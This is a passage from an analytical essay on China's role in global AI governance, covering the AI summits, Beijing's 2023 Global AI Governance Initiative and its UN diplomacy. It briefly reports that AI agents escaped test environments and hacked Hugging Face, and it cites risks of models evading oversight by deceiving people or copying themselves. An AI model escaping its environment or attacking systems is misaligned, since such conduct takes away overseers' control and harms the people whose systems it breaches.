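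China did not sign the next day's ministerial statement, although the British hosts confirmed in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* that it attended in person. Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed. Comparing the official lists shows that 25 of the 28 Bletchley countries signed, all except Brazil, China and Ireland. The signatories included India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda.

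This statement asked for more than any of the others open to China. In the full text, which appears in the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), ministers recognised their role in promoting "credible external evaluations" of frontier models that companies develop in their territory and that could pose severe risks. They planned to help identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. Their examples included models that could help terrorists make chemical or biological weapons, or evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves. They hoped to have proposals ready for the Paris summit nine months later. These were plans and ambitions, but outsiders could have checked whether any proposals existed by then.

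China does not appear to have given a public reason for staying out. The British government said that China had "engaged" in the discussions and that it looked forward to further engagement. *China holds back at Seoul AI summit* (2024), by the consultancy Trivium China, compares China to a guest who comes to the party but won't have fun. The day before, 16 technology companies, including at least one from China, had signed separate commitments to publish how they would measure the risks of their frontier models.

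France renamed the event the AI Action Summit when it hosted in February 2025. French officials had told CSIS that safety would be only one of five topics. China signed the final statement. The United States and Britain declined to sign, citing excessive regulation among other reasons, according to the Lokmat Times.

Chinese speakers used the contrast. At a side event Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, complained that "some countries are trying to shut down collaborative platforms", in remarks later published as *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (2025). The Lokmat Times reported that a Chinese envoy cited the summit the same week in a dispute over DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and called for an environment free of discrimination. The statement committed China to little, and China could use it to argue against restrictions on its companies.

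The division disappeared at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, where China, the United States and Britain all endorsed the declaration. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries and two international organisations as endorsers. In the text, they mostly "take note" of voluntary platforms and guidelines. The declaration refers to "respecting national sovereignty", which suits China, and to "industry-led voluntary measures", which suits the United States. It does not mention frontier models or catastrophic harm. Vice-minister Chen Jiachang presented the 2023 Initiative again and promised support for AI in the Global South, according to *I-AIIG Attends AI Impact Summit 2026 Working Group Meetings and Side Events* (2026), by I-AIIG, an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University.

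| Text | China | United States | Main request to governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Cooperate on frontier risks and build national policies |
| Bletchley safety-testing statement, November 2023 | Not a participant | Joined | Promote outside testing of frontier models |
| Seoul Declaration and annex, May 2024 | Not invited | Signed | Link AI safety institutes |
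| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Attended, did not sign | Signed | Identify thresholds for severe risk |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Signed | Declined | Make AI inclusive and sustainable |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Take note of voluntary schemes |

Counting only the four texts open to both, China and the United States each left one unsigned.

### Why sign three and not the fourth?

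Signing a summit declaration gives China recognition, alongside the other leading AI countries, as a government that takes AI governance seriously. In return, China accepts whatever commitments the text contains. The recognition is more valuable when the United States does not sign, because China then looks more cooperative than its main rival without having changed anything. The Paris summit, where China signed and the United States did not, fits this account well.

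American refusal to sign cannot be the main explanation, though, because China also signed at Bletchley and New Delhi, where the United States did too. A better explanation is how much each text required of governments. China signed the three texts that required little, but not the Seoul statement, which called for governments to help decide when a model is too dangerous. China still got some recognition at Seoul, because Britain's announcement of the statement mentioned its part in the discussions.

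The way the organisers ran the Seoul summit offers another explanation. Ministers built their statement on priorities that leaders had discussed in a session closed to China. They also gave a "unique role" to AI safety institutes, which CSIS describes as growing in number among advanced democracies. A government that insists on equality between states could object to these arrangements even if it accepted the thresholds. China had accepted second-tier treatment at Bletchley, but it agreed to that declaration the day before the smaller session met, whereas in Seoul it knew the arrangement in advance.

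Human rights language is a less likely reason for China's absence from the Seoul ministerial statement. China had accepted such language at Bletchley, and the Seoul ministers tied their reference to human rights law to "each state's obligations". Ireland's absence also suggests that a country can be missing from the list without objecting to the text. I think the statement's demands are the more likely reason, but a single unexplained omission isn't enough evidence to be sure.

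The Seoul summit also fits poorly with the theory of social influence, under which China should give way when it is nearly alone and developing countries are on the other side. Both conditions roughly held, and China stayed out. However, nobody seems to have shamed it in public, so Seoul was not a fair test of the theory.

### Concern, rank or fear of exclusion

Some evidence suggests that China's leaders share the concern about dangerous AI. Xi told the Politburo in 2018 that China should study and prevent AI's potential risks (Qiao-Franco and van Beek, 2025, *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance*). A week before Bletchley, several Chinese academics, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, co-authored a paper calling for tighter regulation of advanced AI. Drexel suspected that officials had cleared the paper, noting that China's authorities do not usually welcome petitions.

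Qiao-Franco and van Beek note that the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so an official who endorses AI *anquan* may be thinking of national security as much as of models that escape control. Drexel also thought that joining the safety discussion could simply give China time to develop its own AI. If fear of catastrophe were China's main motive, the Seoul ministers' statement should have been the easiest for it to sign, because it covered severe risks in the most detail.

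A bid for status that required little of China explains the choice of texts better. It also fits the ministry's eagerness to correct the record about Wu's attendance. It fits the New Delhi summit less well. China again sent a vice-minister, and one participant called the Chinese presence almost nonexistent, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026). The summit overlapped with Chinese New Year, which may be enough to explain the small presence. NDTV reported that India's consul general in Shanghai saw China's decision to attend as a sign of improving relations with India, so China may have gone for a reason that had little to do with AI.

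Qiao-Franco and van Beek stress a third motive, arguing that China's AI diplomacy reflects a wish to shape the rules and a fear of being cut off from the world's economy and technology. That fear had grounds, since the G7 group of rich democracies announced its own code of conduct for AI developers two days before Bletchley, and the leaders in Seoul supported putting it into practice. By attending, China could at least learn what others were planning. Its experts sometimes took a more active part. Liang Zheng, of the Tsinghua institute, joined a working group before New Delhi and made detailed recommendations on the final documents, and a colleague attended a side event on frontier safety at the summit.

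This motive explains more of the record than the other two, because it accounts for China's presence even in Seoul, where it signed nothing. It does not rule out real concern. Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Henshall that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear weapons while remaining hostile. Drexel replied, in effect, that American diplomats see China putting its rivalry with the United States ahead of even shared problems such as climate change.

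On the five tests, the summits provide little evidence that China was constrained. No Chinese ministry or company visibly lost anything because China signed the three statements. If China lost anything, it was most likely some pride, since it twice accepted a lesser role. On precision, China did not sign the statement whose aim was easiest to check. Its message has been consistent, with Chen's 2026 remarks on the Global South closely resembling Wu's from 2023. China has kept the promise to continue talking, but whether it follows the Bletchley agenda of risk-based policies depends on what its regulators do at home.

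The test of how China responds to criticism has barely applied, because Britain's announcement did not criticise China for leaving the Seoul statement unsigned. Governments can sometimes join these texts late. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration almost a year after the summit, and the list of signatories to the text from India's summit grew after Fortune (2026) counted 88 countries and organisations. There is no sign that China has asked to join the Seoul statement or that anyone has pressed it to.

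## The 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative

China wrote the 2023 Initiative alone, without having to bargain over the wording. The Initiative is therefore better evidence of the rules China wants than its responses at the summits, where other governments had drafted the texts. The official English version, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2023), has a short preamble and eleven proposals.

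### The announcement

Xi announced the Initiative in Beijing on 18 October 2023, at a forum marking ten years of the Belt and Road Initiative. *Building an Open, Inclusive and Interconnected World For Common Development* (Xi, 2023) listed eight steps that China would take for its Belt and Road partners. The fifth step, on science and technology, included two sentences on the AI initiative. Some of the other steps had budgets, including a 350 billion yuan financing window at each of two state banks, but the AI initiative had none. The forum did provide a suitable audience, since more than 150 countries had signed Belt and Road documents by then. Xi also told the forum that China stood against "unilateral sanctions, economic coercion and decoupling".

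The day before, the United States had tightened its controls on selling advanced chips to China, as the Bureau of Industry and Security explains in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Supercomputing* (2023). The new rules added a limit on a chip's "performance density", to stop manufacturers from designing around the existing limit. They also required a licence to sell controlled chips anywhere in the world to a company headquartered in China. The bureau justified the controls mainly by citing China's military modernisation.

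China almost certainly began drafting the Initiative before these rules came out, although it looks like a reply to them. Chinese diplomats were already objecting to "ideological lines" in AI in December 2021, ten months before the United States introduced the chip controls. Their objection was to a wider American policy of working on technology with allies and keeping China out. Huang, in *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, quotes China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, telling the Security Council in July 2023 that "a certain developed country" was building "exclusive small clubs". Huang also notes that the Initiative appeared just before two meetings of the kind Zhang had in mind, the Bletchley summit and a new round of the G7's talks on AI.

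### What the principles would require

The first proposal is that countries take a "people-centered approach" and develop AI for the wellbeing of humanity. It would require almost nothing of China or anyone else. The rights it mentions belong to "humanity", and the phrase "human rights" appears nowhere in the text, although China accepted the phrase at Bletchley two weeks later. While the proposal does not respond to any particular American measure, the US bureau had just listed facial-recognition surveillance among its concerns. A duty to humanity as a whole gives little support to an individual who objects to such surveillance.

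Under the second, more demanding proposal, anyone who supplies AI to another country should respect its sovereignty and "strictly abide by" its laws. This applies to Chinese companies that sell AI abroad as much as to American ones. China also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's "social systems". Huang connects this opposition with Chinese policymakers' fear of losing control of information after the release of ChatGPT.

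The fourth proposal contains China's main complaints. China argues that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". The reference to social systems matters most to China because it rules out treating a country differently for having a communist government. China also calls for sharing AI knowledge and releasing the technology under open-source terms, which would require China to share too. ChinaTalk, the newsletter that published Huang's article, called it awkward that China's internet regulator had recently blocked Hugging Face, a website where developers share open models.

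The same proposal opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". To comply, governments would have to give up American-led groupings that exclude China, but the United States kept forming them. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes the summary of a 2024 Senate bill that told US departments to seek coalitions with "like-minded countries" on AI standards. China would also have to keep its own groupings open. Two months before the Initiative, Xi had proposed an AI study group within BRICS, a club of large emerging economies. China could say that this group obstructs nobody, but the G7 could say the same of its code of conduct for AI developers. The Initiative's next sentence opposes "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain, which plainly refers to chip controls.

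The fifth proposal, on safety, borrows from Western proposals more than it criticises the West. China suggests a system of testing "based on AI risk levels", which Huang compares to American, British and European proposals. Every country, including China, would have to build such a system, but the text does not define the levels or say who should do the testing. It also says that developers, Chinese and foreign alike, should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but does not define human control.

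In the last proposal, China asks for developing countries to have a greater voice and receive assistance. Rich countries would have to share the influence they hold in bodies such as the G7. As a leader in AI, China would have to provide aid, though the text does not mention an amount. China also supports "discussions within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution to govern AI". This position counters the American preference for smaller forums. It commits China to favouring talks, but not to accepting any decisions such an institution might make.

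### Whom the clauses bind

The Initiative does not mention China or the United States by name, and formally none of its clauses binds only one of the two. Its eleven proposals contain 26 sentences, 22 of which have "we" as the subject. In 16 of those, "we" should or must do something, and the word means everybody. In the other six, "we" oppose, support or call for something, and the word means China. Of the remaining four sentences, two are about "all countries", one is about "R&D entities", and one begins "Efforts should be made" without specifying who should make them.

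Two sentences in the Initiative are directed against American policy as of October 2023, the ones on exclusive groups and coercive measures. The call for open-source release could be counted as a third, since the leading American companies kept their best models closed. No sentence is directed against Chinese policy, though critics could use several against China, including those on host countries' laws, manipulating opinion abroad, and discrimination by ethnicity or belief. One sentence places a special but very light duty on "major countries", the class in which China puts itself, to take "a prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI.

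China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) on the same day as the Initiative. Its list of the Initiative's core components includes opposition to exclusive groups but omits human control, privacy, discrimination and military AI.

### Where the wording came from

Much of the 2023 initiative's framing comes from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global Initiative on Data Security* (2020), which Wang Yi announced that September. Its English text already contained the call to put "equal emphasis on development and security", the appeal to "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits", and the line "To make this happen, we would like to suggest the following".

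*China's 'Global Data Security Initiative'* (2022), from DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates Chinese technology policy, reports that many observers saw the data security initiative as an answer to the Clean Network, a Trump administration programme to keep Chinese technology out of internet infrastructure. Russia, Pakistan, Tanzania and others expressed support for the initiative, and the Arab League agreed a related text with China in 2021. Chinese officials then promoted the initiative much less.

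The 2020 initiative was considerably more specific than the 2023 Initiative. It called on companies not to install backdoors, which are hidden ways into a product. It also called on states not to make their companies bring home data generated abroad, or to obtain data located in another country without permission. China asked other states to confirm these commitments in bilateral, regional and international agreements, a request that the 2023 Initiative does not include.

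China took the Initiative's more political phrases from two later papers. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), which covers military AI, opposed "drawing ideological lines" and asked "major countries" in particular to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. It also asked them to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage", a request China left out of the 2023 Initiative.

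The second was the Chinese government's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022). It already contained the objection to "exclusive groups", the idea of managing AI in tiers, and human control. But in 2022 China wrote that governments should require developers to keep AI under human control, while in 2023 it wrote only that developers should do so. The change removed a duty that would have applied to China's own regulators. China also dropped its advice that governments keep worst-case scenarios in mind and have developers avoid using dangerous technologies prematurely.

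The Global AI Governance Initiative made one of China's earlier commitments more definite. In February 2023, the Chinese government published *The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper* (2023), which sets out Xi's proposals on international security and offers to promote an "international mechanism with broad participation" for AI. Eight months later, China proposed an institution instead of a mechanism and wanted governments to discuss it within the UN.

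### What China added and dropped later

The initiative's first successor, the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), came out of the World AI Conference in July 2024. It calls the UN the "main channel" for governing AI, which the 2023 text did not, and adds passages on jobs, hacking, public consultation and care for the elderly. It drops the sentences on exclusive groups, coercive measures and military AI, keeping only a mild wish to "avoid technical barriers". It also replaces developers' duty to keep AI under control with a reference to "human decision-making and supervision". The declaration repeatedly uses phrases such as "we agree" and "we are committed", but the published text names no signatories. China probably left out its quarrel with Washington to make the declaration easier for others to support.

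Premier Li Qiang presented the next version, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), in July 2025. It has 13 points and is more concrete about institutions than the 2023 initiative. It names three international standards bodies, supports two new UN mechanisms (a scientific panel and a regular dialogue among governments), and proposes standards for the energy and water that AI uses. It encourages "leading countries in AI", which must include China, to set up joint laboratories, run training programmes and build platforms through which countries could recognise each other's safety assessments.

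The plan omits human control, though "controllability" remains among its aims. It also narrows the earlier call for openness to the open flow of "non-sensitive technology resources". Each government can presumably decide what is sensitive. The United States justifies its chip controls in much the same way, so the exception weakens China's complaint about them.

China continued to express the positions it had omitted. In his Shanghai speech of July 2026, Xi again stressed that AI must always remain under human control. He also urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", according to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). China seems to voice its grievances when it speaks for itself but leave them out of texts it wants others to adopt.

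The official English text of 2023 uses "security" where earlier statements used "safety". Both words translate *anquan*, and the English versions of 2024 and 2025 use "safety" again, so the translators may simply have had different habits. Huang also suggests that the change reflected China's turn towards more practical concerns, but the later texts make this doubtful.

### The argument over fairness

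Chinese officials defended the Initiative by linking access to AI with responsibility. Gao Lin, of the internet regulator, called it a "solemn commitment" at the November 2023 press conference and asked, "if we cannot develop together, how can we govern together?", according to a transcript that Geopolitechs published. The argument is somewhat persuasive, because a country without advanced AI gains little from accepting limits that others have written. It is less persuasive as a condition for cooperation, because the nuclear powers agreed to stop test explosions without first helping one another build warheads.

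Scholars at Tsinghua University have developed the case. In *China's vision for global AI governance*, Xiao (2026) describes the Initiative as a "normative foundation" and the 2025 plan as the move to practical cooperation. Xiao argues that AI governance should not become a tool of containment, and that many developing countries care more about uses in health and farming than about the risks of frontier models. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, adds that a few countries and companies dominate computing power, models and standard-setting, while others may remain mere "rule adopters".

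In *Solidarity, inclusiveness and a future for all*, Liang (2025) contrasts China's 2025 plan with one that the White House had published three days earlier. The American plan aimed to stop adversaries "free-riding on our innovation and investment" and to enforce chip controls more strictly. Liang also counts 20 uses of "global" in the Chinese plan. The word count is poor evidence, but the comparison of aims is fair, because China's text offers every country the same rights and gives China no privileges, while the American plan puts American advantage first.

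Critics reply that equal rights for states can leave the people in them unprotected. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, argues that China treats AI governance as a way to entrench state control and wants the rules abroad to resemble its own. The 2023 text only partly supports Basu's argument. It includes a separate proposal on sovereignty and a call for "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries", which would help any government deflect questions about surveillance. But it also covers privacy and discrimination, and lists democracy and freedom among humanity's common values.

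Basu also warns that a Chinese language model might censor subjects such as the right to protest wherever people use it. If that broke a host country's law, the host government could hold China to the second proposal. The sovereignty principle, which critics regard as protecting China, could therefore also restrain Chinese companies.

Basu's doubts about other countries' support for China have held up less well. In May 2026 Basu wrote that developing countries had not backed the institutions China was proposing, but two months later 29 states signed WAICO's founding agreement. Joining the organisation does not mean endorsing every principle behind it, but it is a stronger commitment than attending seminars.

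Another objection is that the principles are too broad to hold China to. Naoko Eto, a specialist on China, found the text "short" and lacking in depth in the Institute of Geoeconomics' *How AI fits into China's raft of global initiatives*. Eto expected China to use non-interference to protect its domestic rules while it courted developing countries. As an example of what can happen to such principles, Huang cites a UNESCO declaration that China joined in 2021. The declaration called for an end to mass surveillance, a pledge that Huang says would have banned China's own practices.

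### How precise are the promises?

Outsiders would need to know who must act and what counts as failure to tell whether a government had broken one of these promises, and a deadline or an inspecting body would help. None of the 26 sentences sets a deadline, a number or a risk threshold, or names a body to check compliance. Trivium China's *Can't every AI superpower just get along?* (2023) fairly described the Initiative the day after its release as "high-level principles", though some are vaguer than others.

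| Promise in the 2023 text | Who must act | Could outsiders detect a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the laws of countries that buy AI | Suppliers | Yes, because local courts and regulators can decide |
| Impose no coercive measures on the supply chain | All governments | Mostly, because governments publish export controls |
| Form no exclusive groups to obstruct others | All governments | Partly, because membership is public but purpose is arguable |
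| Support UN talks on an institution | China | Yes, from its votes and statements |
| Release AI under open-source terms | Nobody in particular | No, because nobody has to release any given model |
| Promote testing by risk level | Everybody | Only if a country did no testing at all |
| Keep AI under human control | Developers | Only after an obvious loss of control |
| Assist developing countries | Nobody in particular | Only if a country gave nothing |

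Most of the promises that can be checked were easy for China to keep. Chinese companies selling abroad have to obey local law anyway, and UN talks suit China. The rule against coercive measures would have required a large and visible change from the United States. The promises that might have been difficult for China to keep, on testing and human control, are among the hardest to check.

China wrote the 2023 initiative alone, so it did not need vague wording to reach agreement. It may have kept the text general to attract support later, which is a reasonable aim for a first statement about a fast-moving technology. But that does not explain why it weakened wording it had already published, such as the duty of governments to require human control. The 2020 ban on backdoors also shows that China can write a rule specific enough for an engineer to detect whether China has broken it.

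The later plans are only slightly easier to check. Outsiders can see whether China supports the two UN mechanisms and whether the joint laboratories open, but the 2025 plan gives no dates or funding amounts. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026), the state planning body and other departments issued another AI cooperation plan in July 2026, covering eight areas, including data, computing power and open-source development. These departments have more power over companies than diplomats do. Yet the plan's safety section, as Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance describes it, repeats almost word for word a line from 2025 about open platforms for sharing best practices.

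A plan on AI ethics, which the industry ministry helped to guide, came out the same day. Most of it concerns cooperation and national approaches to regulation, but according to CADE's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026), it also calls for teaching AI ethics within China's national education system. This promise is modest, but China is the country that has to act on it, and anyone who can read a Chinese school curriculum will be able to check whether it has.

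## Why China wants AI governed through the United Nations

In the 2023 Initiative, China supported talks at the UN on an institution to govern AI. Its diplomats have since taken a broader position, known as UN-centred governance, that states should make the rules for AI in the United Nations, where they all have a seat, and not in smaller groups such as the G7. They usually say the UN should be the "main channel", but this doesn't specify which UN body should decide what, or how much states may do elsewhere.

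So far, the UN's work on AI governance has consisted of General Assembly resolutions, Security Council debates, a scientific panel, and an annual meeting of governments called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. None of these has produced a binding rule on how countries may build or use AI.

### A setting that suits China

China risks little by having AI governed through the UN. It can ignore the General Assembly's recommendations, veto binding decisions in the Security Council and decline to join a treaty, so the UN has no ordinary way to impose an AI rule on it. The G7 cannot legally bind China either, but its members could agree, without giving China a say, on standards that Chinese companies would have to meet to sell in some of the world's richest markets.

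The UN also suits China both as a major power and as a developing country. China is one of five permanent members of the Security Council, a status that does not depend on the hosts of an AI summit. In the General Assembly, it negotiates alongside a bloc of more than 130 developing countries that calls itself "the Group of 77 and China" and holds a majority because each state has one vote. Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło (2026) ask in *Framing AI at the UN*, their study of Chinese speeches, whether China truly prefers inclusive governance or has simply chosen a favourable venue. Both could be true. Whatever China's motives, there is an argument for including every country, since most have no seat in the G7 and many of those will use AI systems they had no part in designing.

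Basu goes further and describes the UN as a body that China increasingly believes it can control. But China's influence there is limited, and its advantage is mainly defensive. It has one of 193 votes in the General Assembly, and the United States can veto its proposals in the Security Council.

Consensus strengthens this advantage. When diplomats want every state to accept a text, any government can press them to weaken it, so the result rarely restricts what states do at home. This suits a government that wants to keep its freedom of action. If a government thought AI was about to cause a catastrophe and wanted strict rules quickly, consensus would be a strange choice, unless it also believed that rules without universal support would fail.

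### From the first Council debate to the scientific panel

The Security Council held its first meeting on AI on 18 July 2023. In *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*, China's ambassador, Zhang (2023), supported a "central coordinating role" for the UN in developing guiding principles. Each country would then build a system of AI governance suited to its "national conditions". Zhang was firmer on safety, demanding that humans always be able to "press the stop button at critical moments" and that leading companies avoid developing technologies that might have serious consequences.

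In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI without a vote. The United States drafted it, and more than 120 countries co-sponsored it, including China. The resolution covers only civilian AI and links safe and trustworthy systems to sustainable development. It also calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with international human rights law, a stronger statement on rights than any in the Bletchley Declaration. This places little constraint on China because the resolution is a recommendation and each government judges its own systems, but critics of Chinese surveillance can now quote a text that China co-sponsored.

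China's own resolution followed on 1 July 2024, with more than 140 co-sponsors and American support. It also dealt with civilian AI and passed by consensus. It focused on capacity building and encouraged international cooperation to help developing countries acquire AI skills and gain a greater voice in governance. It called for an "open, fair, and non-discriminatory business environment", in the words of a Chinese summary translated by Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło. A government could read that phrase as a mild objection to export controls, but the United States could accept it because the resolution does not mention them. China's UN mission said the adoption showed China's "responsible attitude" and "important leading role". Each power supported the other's resolution without having to change its own policies.

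In December 2024 China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that China had promoted the Group of Friends on AI capacity building after the resolution passed. China and Zambia chair the group, which Basu says includes eighty countries and UN entities. Basu reverses the order of events, writing that the group put the resolution forward. Since the group came after the resolution, it was a way for China to keep the resolution's sponsors together.

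In September 2024 world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding UN agreement on digital cooperation in which they promised to set up the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. That month Wang Yi, the foreign minister, made the strongest version of China's argument. "There is only one system and one set of rules in the world," he said. He described the UN as the core of that system and said states must build a mechanism for governing AI within the UN framework.

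The United States was also using the UN. In December 2024 Secretary of State Antony Blinken was due to chair a Council meeting on AI, which the United Nations listed as a "signature event" of the American presidency. Fu told the meeting that AI was "not a cake for a small group of people" (Zhang, 2024, *China's envoy*) and objected to discriminatory barriers. The two powers disagreed about who was excluding whom, but both treated the Council as a proper place to discuss the issue.

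The General Assembly settled the details of the panel and the Dialogue in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity. They summarise the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, but do not tell governments what to do. Governments and others compare their approaches at the Dialogue once a year. Both the panel and the Dialogue cover only non-military AI.

China does not appear to have published what it asked for in these negotiations, but the result closely matches its diplomats' public statements at the time. It provides for universal participation, pays attention to developing countries and creates no power over any state. In September 2025 Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu called the resolution a "significant step forward" and said China wanted to build a global framework "gradually". The day before, he had told the Security Council that the world "urgently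 needs to reach a consensus" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting*, 2025). The two statements are compatible, but neither set a date.

When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries, including China, voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. China had kept roughly the same position since 2023 and now looked more cooperative than the United States, partly because the American position had changed.

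### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. In a discussion on "Bridging AI Divides", China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, asked all parties to uphold the UN's role as the main channel and to focus on capacity building, according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who had opened the meeting, also wanted wider access to AI, but said that any future agreement must put safety first, especially the safety of children, according to 张 (2026), in *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system*. The theme of Jia's session explains some of this difference in emphasis.

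Jia also proposed the idea of "digital sovereignty", defining it as the right of countries to choose AI products independently, without being forced to take sides. Later that month, China submitted a position paper to separate UN talks on cybersecurity. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026) presents respect for digital sovereignty as a new principle that builds on China's older principle of "cyber sovereignty".

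Sovereignty usually means a government's authority over its own territory. Jia's definition is closer to a customer's freedom to choose a supplier, which would help Chinese companies in countries that the United States has urged to avoid them. It could also help poorer countries, which may get better terms when American and Chinese suppliers compete. If China applied the principle consistently, it would have to accept a government's decision to buy American systems or to exclude Chinese ones.

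### China and the United States on 23 September 2026

France called a Security Council meeting on AI and international security for 23 September 2026. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. Two months earlier, AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped from their test environments and hacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face addressed the Council.

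The American speaker, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, said that worries about AI were no reason to pause its development or "constrain it with new global governance structure", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He said international dialogue could continue but "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

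Fu Cong took the opposite view, that the UN should be the main channel, and called for a global framework with broad consensus "at an early date", which was more urgent than Ma's "gradually" the year before. Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) gives the fullest account of the speech. Fu asked states to improve supervision, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and to stop terrorists and criminals from misusing AI. On military AI, Fu said humans must keep the final decision. Fu also wanted technology companies to submit to public regulation and oversight, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

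The speeches differed less over limits on AI. China Daily (2026) reported that Fu had warned at a July briefing that "if you have too much regulation, then you stifle innovation", but also thought it dangerous to give companies free rein. Both governments were competing for customers. Kratsios invited America's "allies and partners" to share in the benefits of its technology, while Fu promoted open-source models and accused unnamed major powers of seeking "digital hegemony".

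The experts and company heads had asked for more specific measures. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed an agreement not to use AI to develop biological weapons, along with systems for states to verify one another's commitments. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way of reporting them. Fu's calls for emergency response and cross-border cooperation could include incident reporting. But in Xinhua's account of the speech, Fu did not address verification, the proposal that would have required the most from China.

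In the Security Council's discussion of AI, France's foreign minister urged states to write rules within the UN and set up a global mechanism, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026). France, an American ally, was therefore closer to China than to the United States on the choice of forum. Russia wanted each state to decide its own controls, with only consensual talks between governments. China asked for more international cooperation than Russia did, so its concern for sovereignty does not mean it rejects every common rule.

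The next day Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too. A few hours later, standing beside Trump at the White House, Xi spoke of a shared responsibility to keep AI under human control. Roytburg observes that such language lets China present itself as the responsible party. American opposition makes this much easier. China can support global governance without expecting to be bound by a strong version of it soon, because the United States would block one.

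### What Chinese diplomats talk about

Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło, at the University of Łódź in Poland, studied China's language at the UN more systematically. They collected the original Chinese texts of 794 speeches, given by Chinese diplomats in 2024 and 2025, from the website of China's UN mission. They marked passages on seven themes and counted how often two themes appeared in the same passage. AI accounted for 322 of the 8,451 marked passages, or about 4%.

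When the diplomats discussed AI, they usually connected it with development (40% of the overlaps) or governance (29%). Security made up 13%, and criticism of hegemony and the West made up less than 2%. Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło conclude that talk of AI "remains largely detached" from the language of rivalry.

These shares depend partly on how common each theme is. Chinese diplomats mention development constantly, so it will often appear beside AI even if they see no special link between them. Dividing the overlaps by the number of passages on each theme corrects for this:

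| Theme | Marked passages | Overlaps with AI | Overlaps per 100 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 645 | 121 | 18.8 |
| Development | 2,764 | 165 | 6.0 |
| Economy | 619 | 29 | 4.7 |
| Hegemony and the West | 232 | 7 | 3.0 |
| Security | 1,930 | 54 | 2.8 |
| Society | 1,939 | 36 | 1.9 |

By this measure, governance is by far the theme most closely linked to AI, and criticism of the West is linked to AI about as closely as security is. The figure for criticism of the West is uncertain because it rests on seven overlaps, and the study elsewhere gives the total for that theme as 196 passages. Still, hostile language may make up a small share of AI speeches mainly because Chinese diplomats seldom use it at the UN on any subject.

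The study's main conclusion is that China practises "flexible norm entrepreneurship". A norm entrepreneur promotes a standard of behaviour and tries to persuade others to adopt it. China's approach is flexible because it promotes principles, such as fairness and inclusiveness, that almost any political system can accept. Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło argue that China keeps these principles vague on purpose, to attract developing countries, limit outside scrutiny and remain free to do as it likes at home. They also note that the speeches avoid the subjects of surveillance, cross-border data flows and the enforcement of rules.

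The speeches fit this description, but counting themes cannot show that the vagueness is deliberate. China's weakening of its earlier wording in the 2023 Initiative is better evidence of intent. The study also does not compare the speeches with American, Indian or European ones, and diplomats from most countries speak vaguely when they want wide support. Its seven themes did not include surveillance or data, so the finding that the speeches are silent on these topics rests on the researchers' reading and not on the count.

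### Where China's support stops

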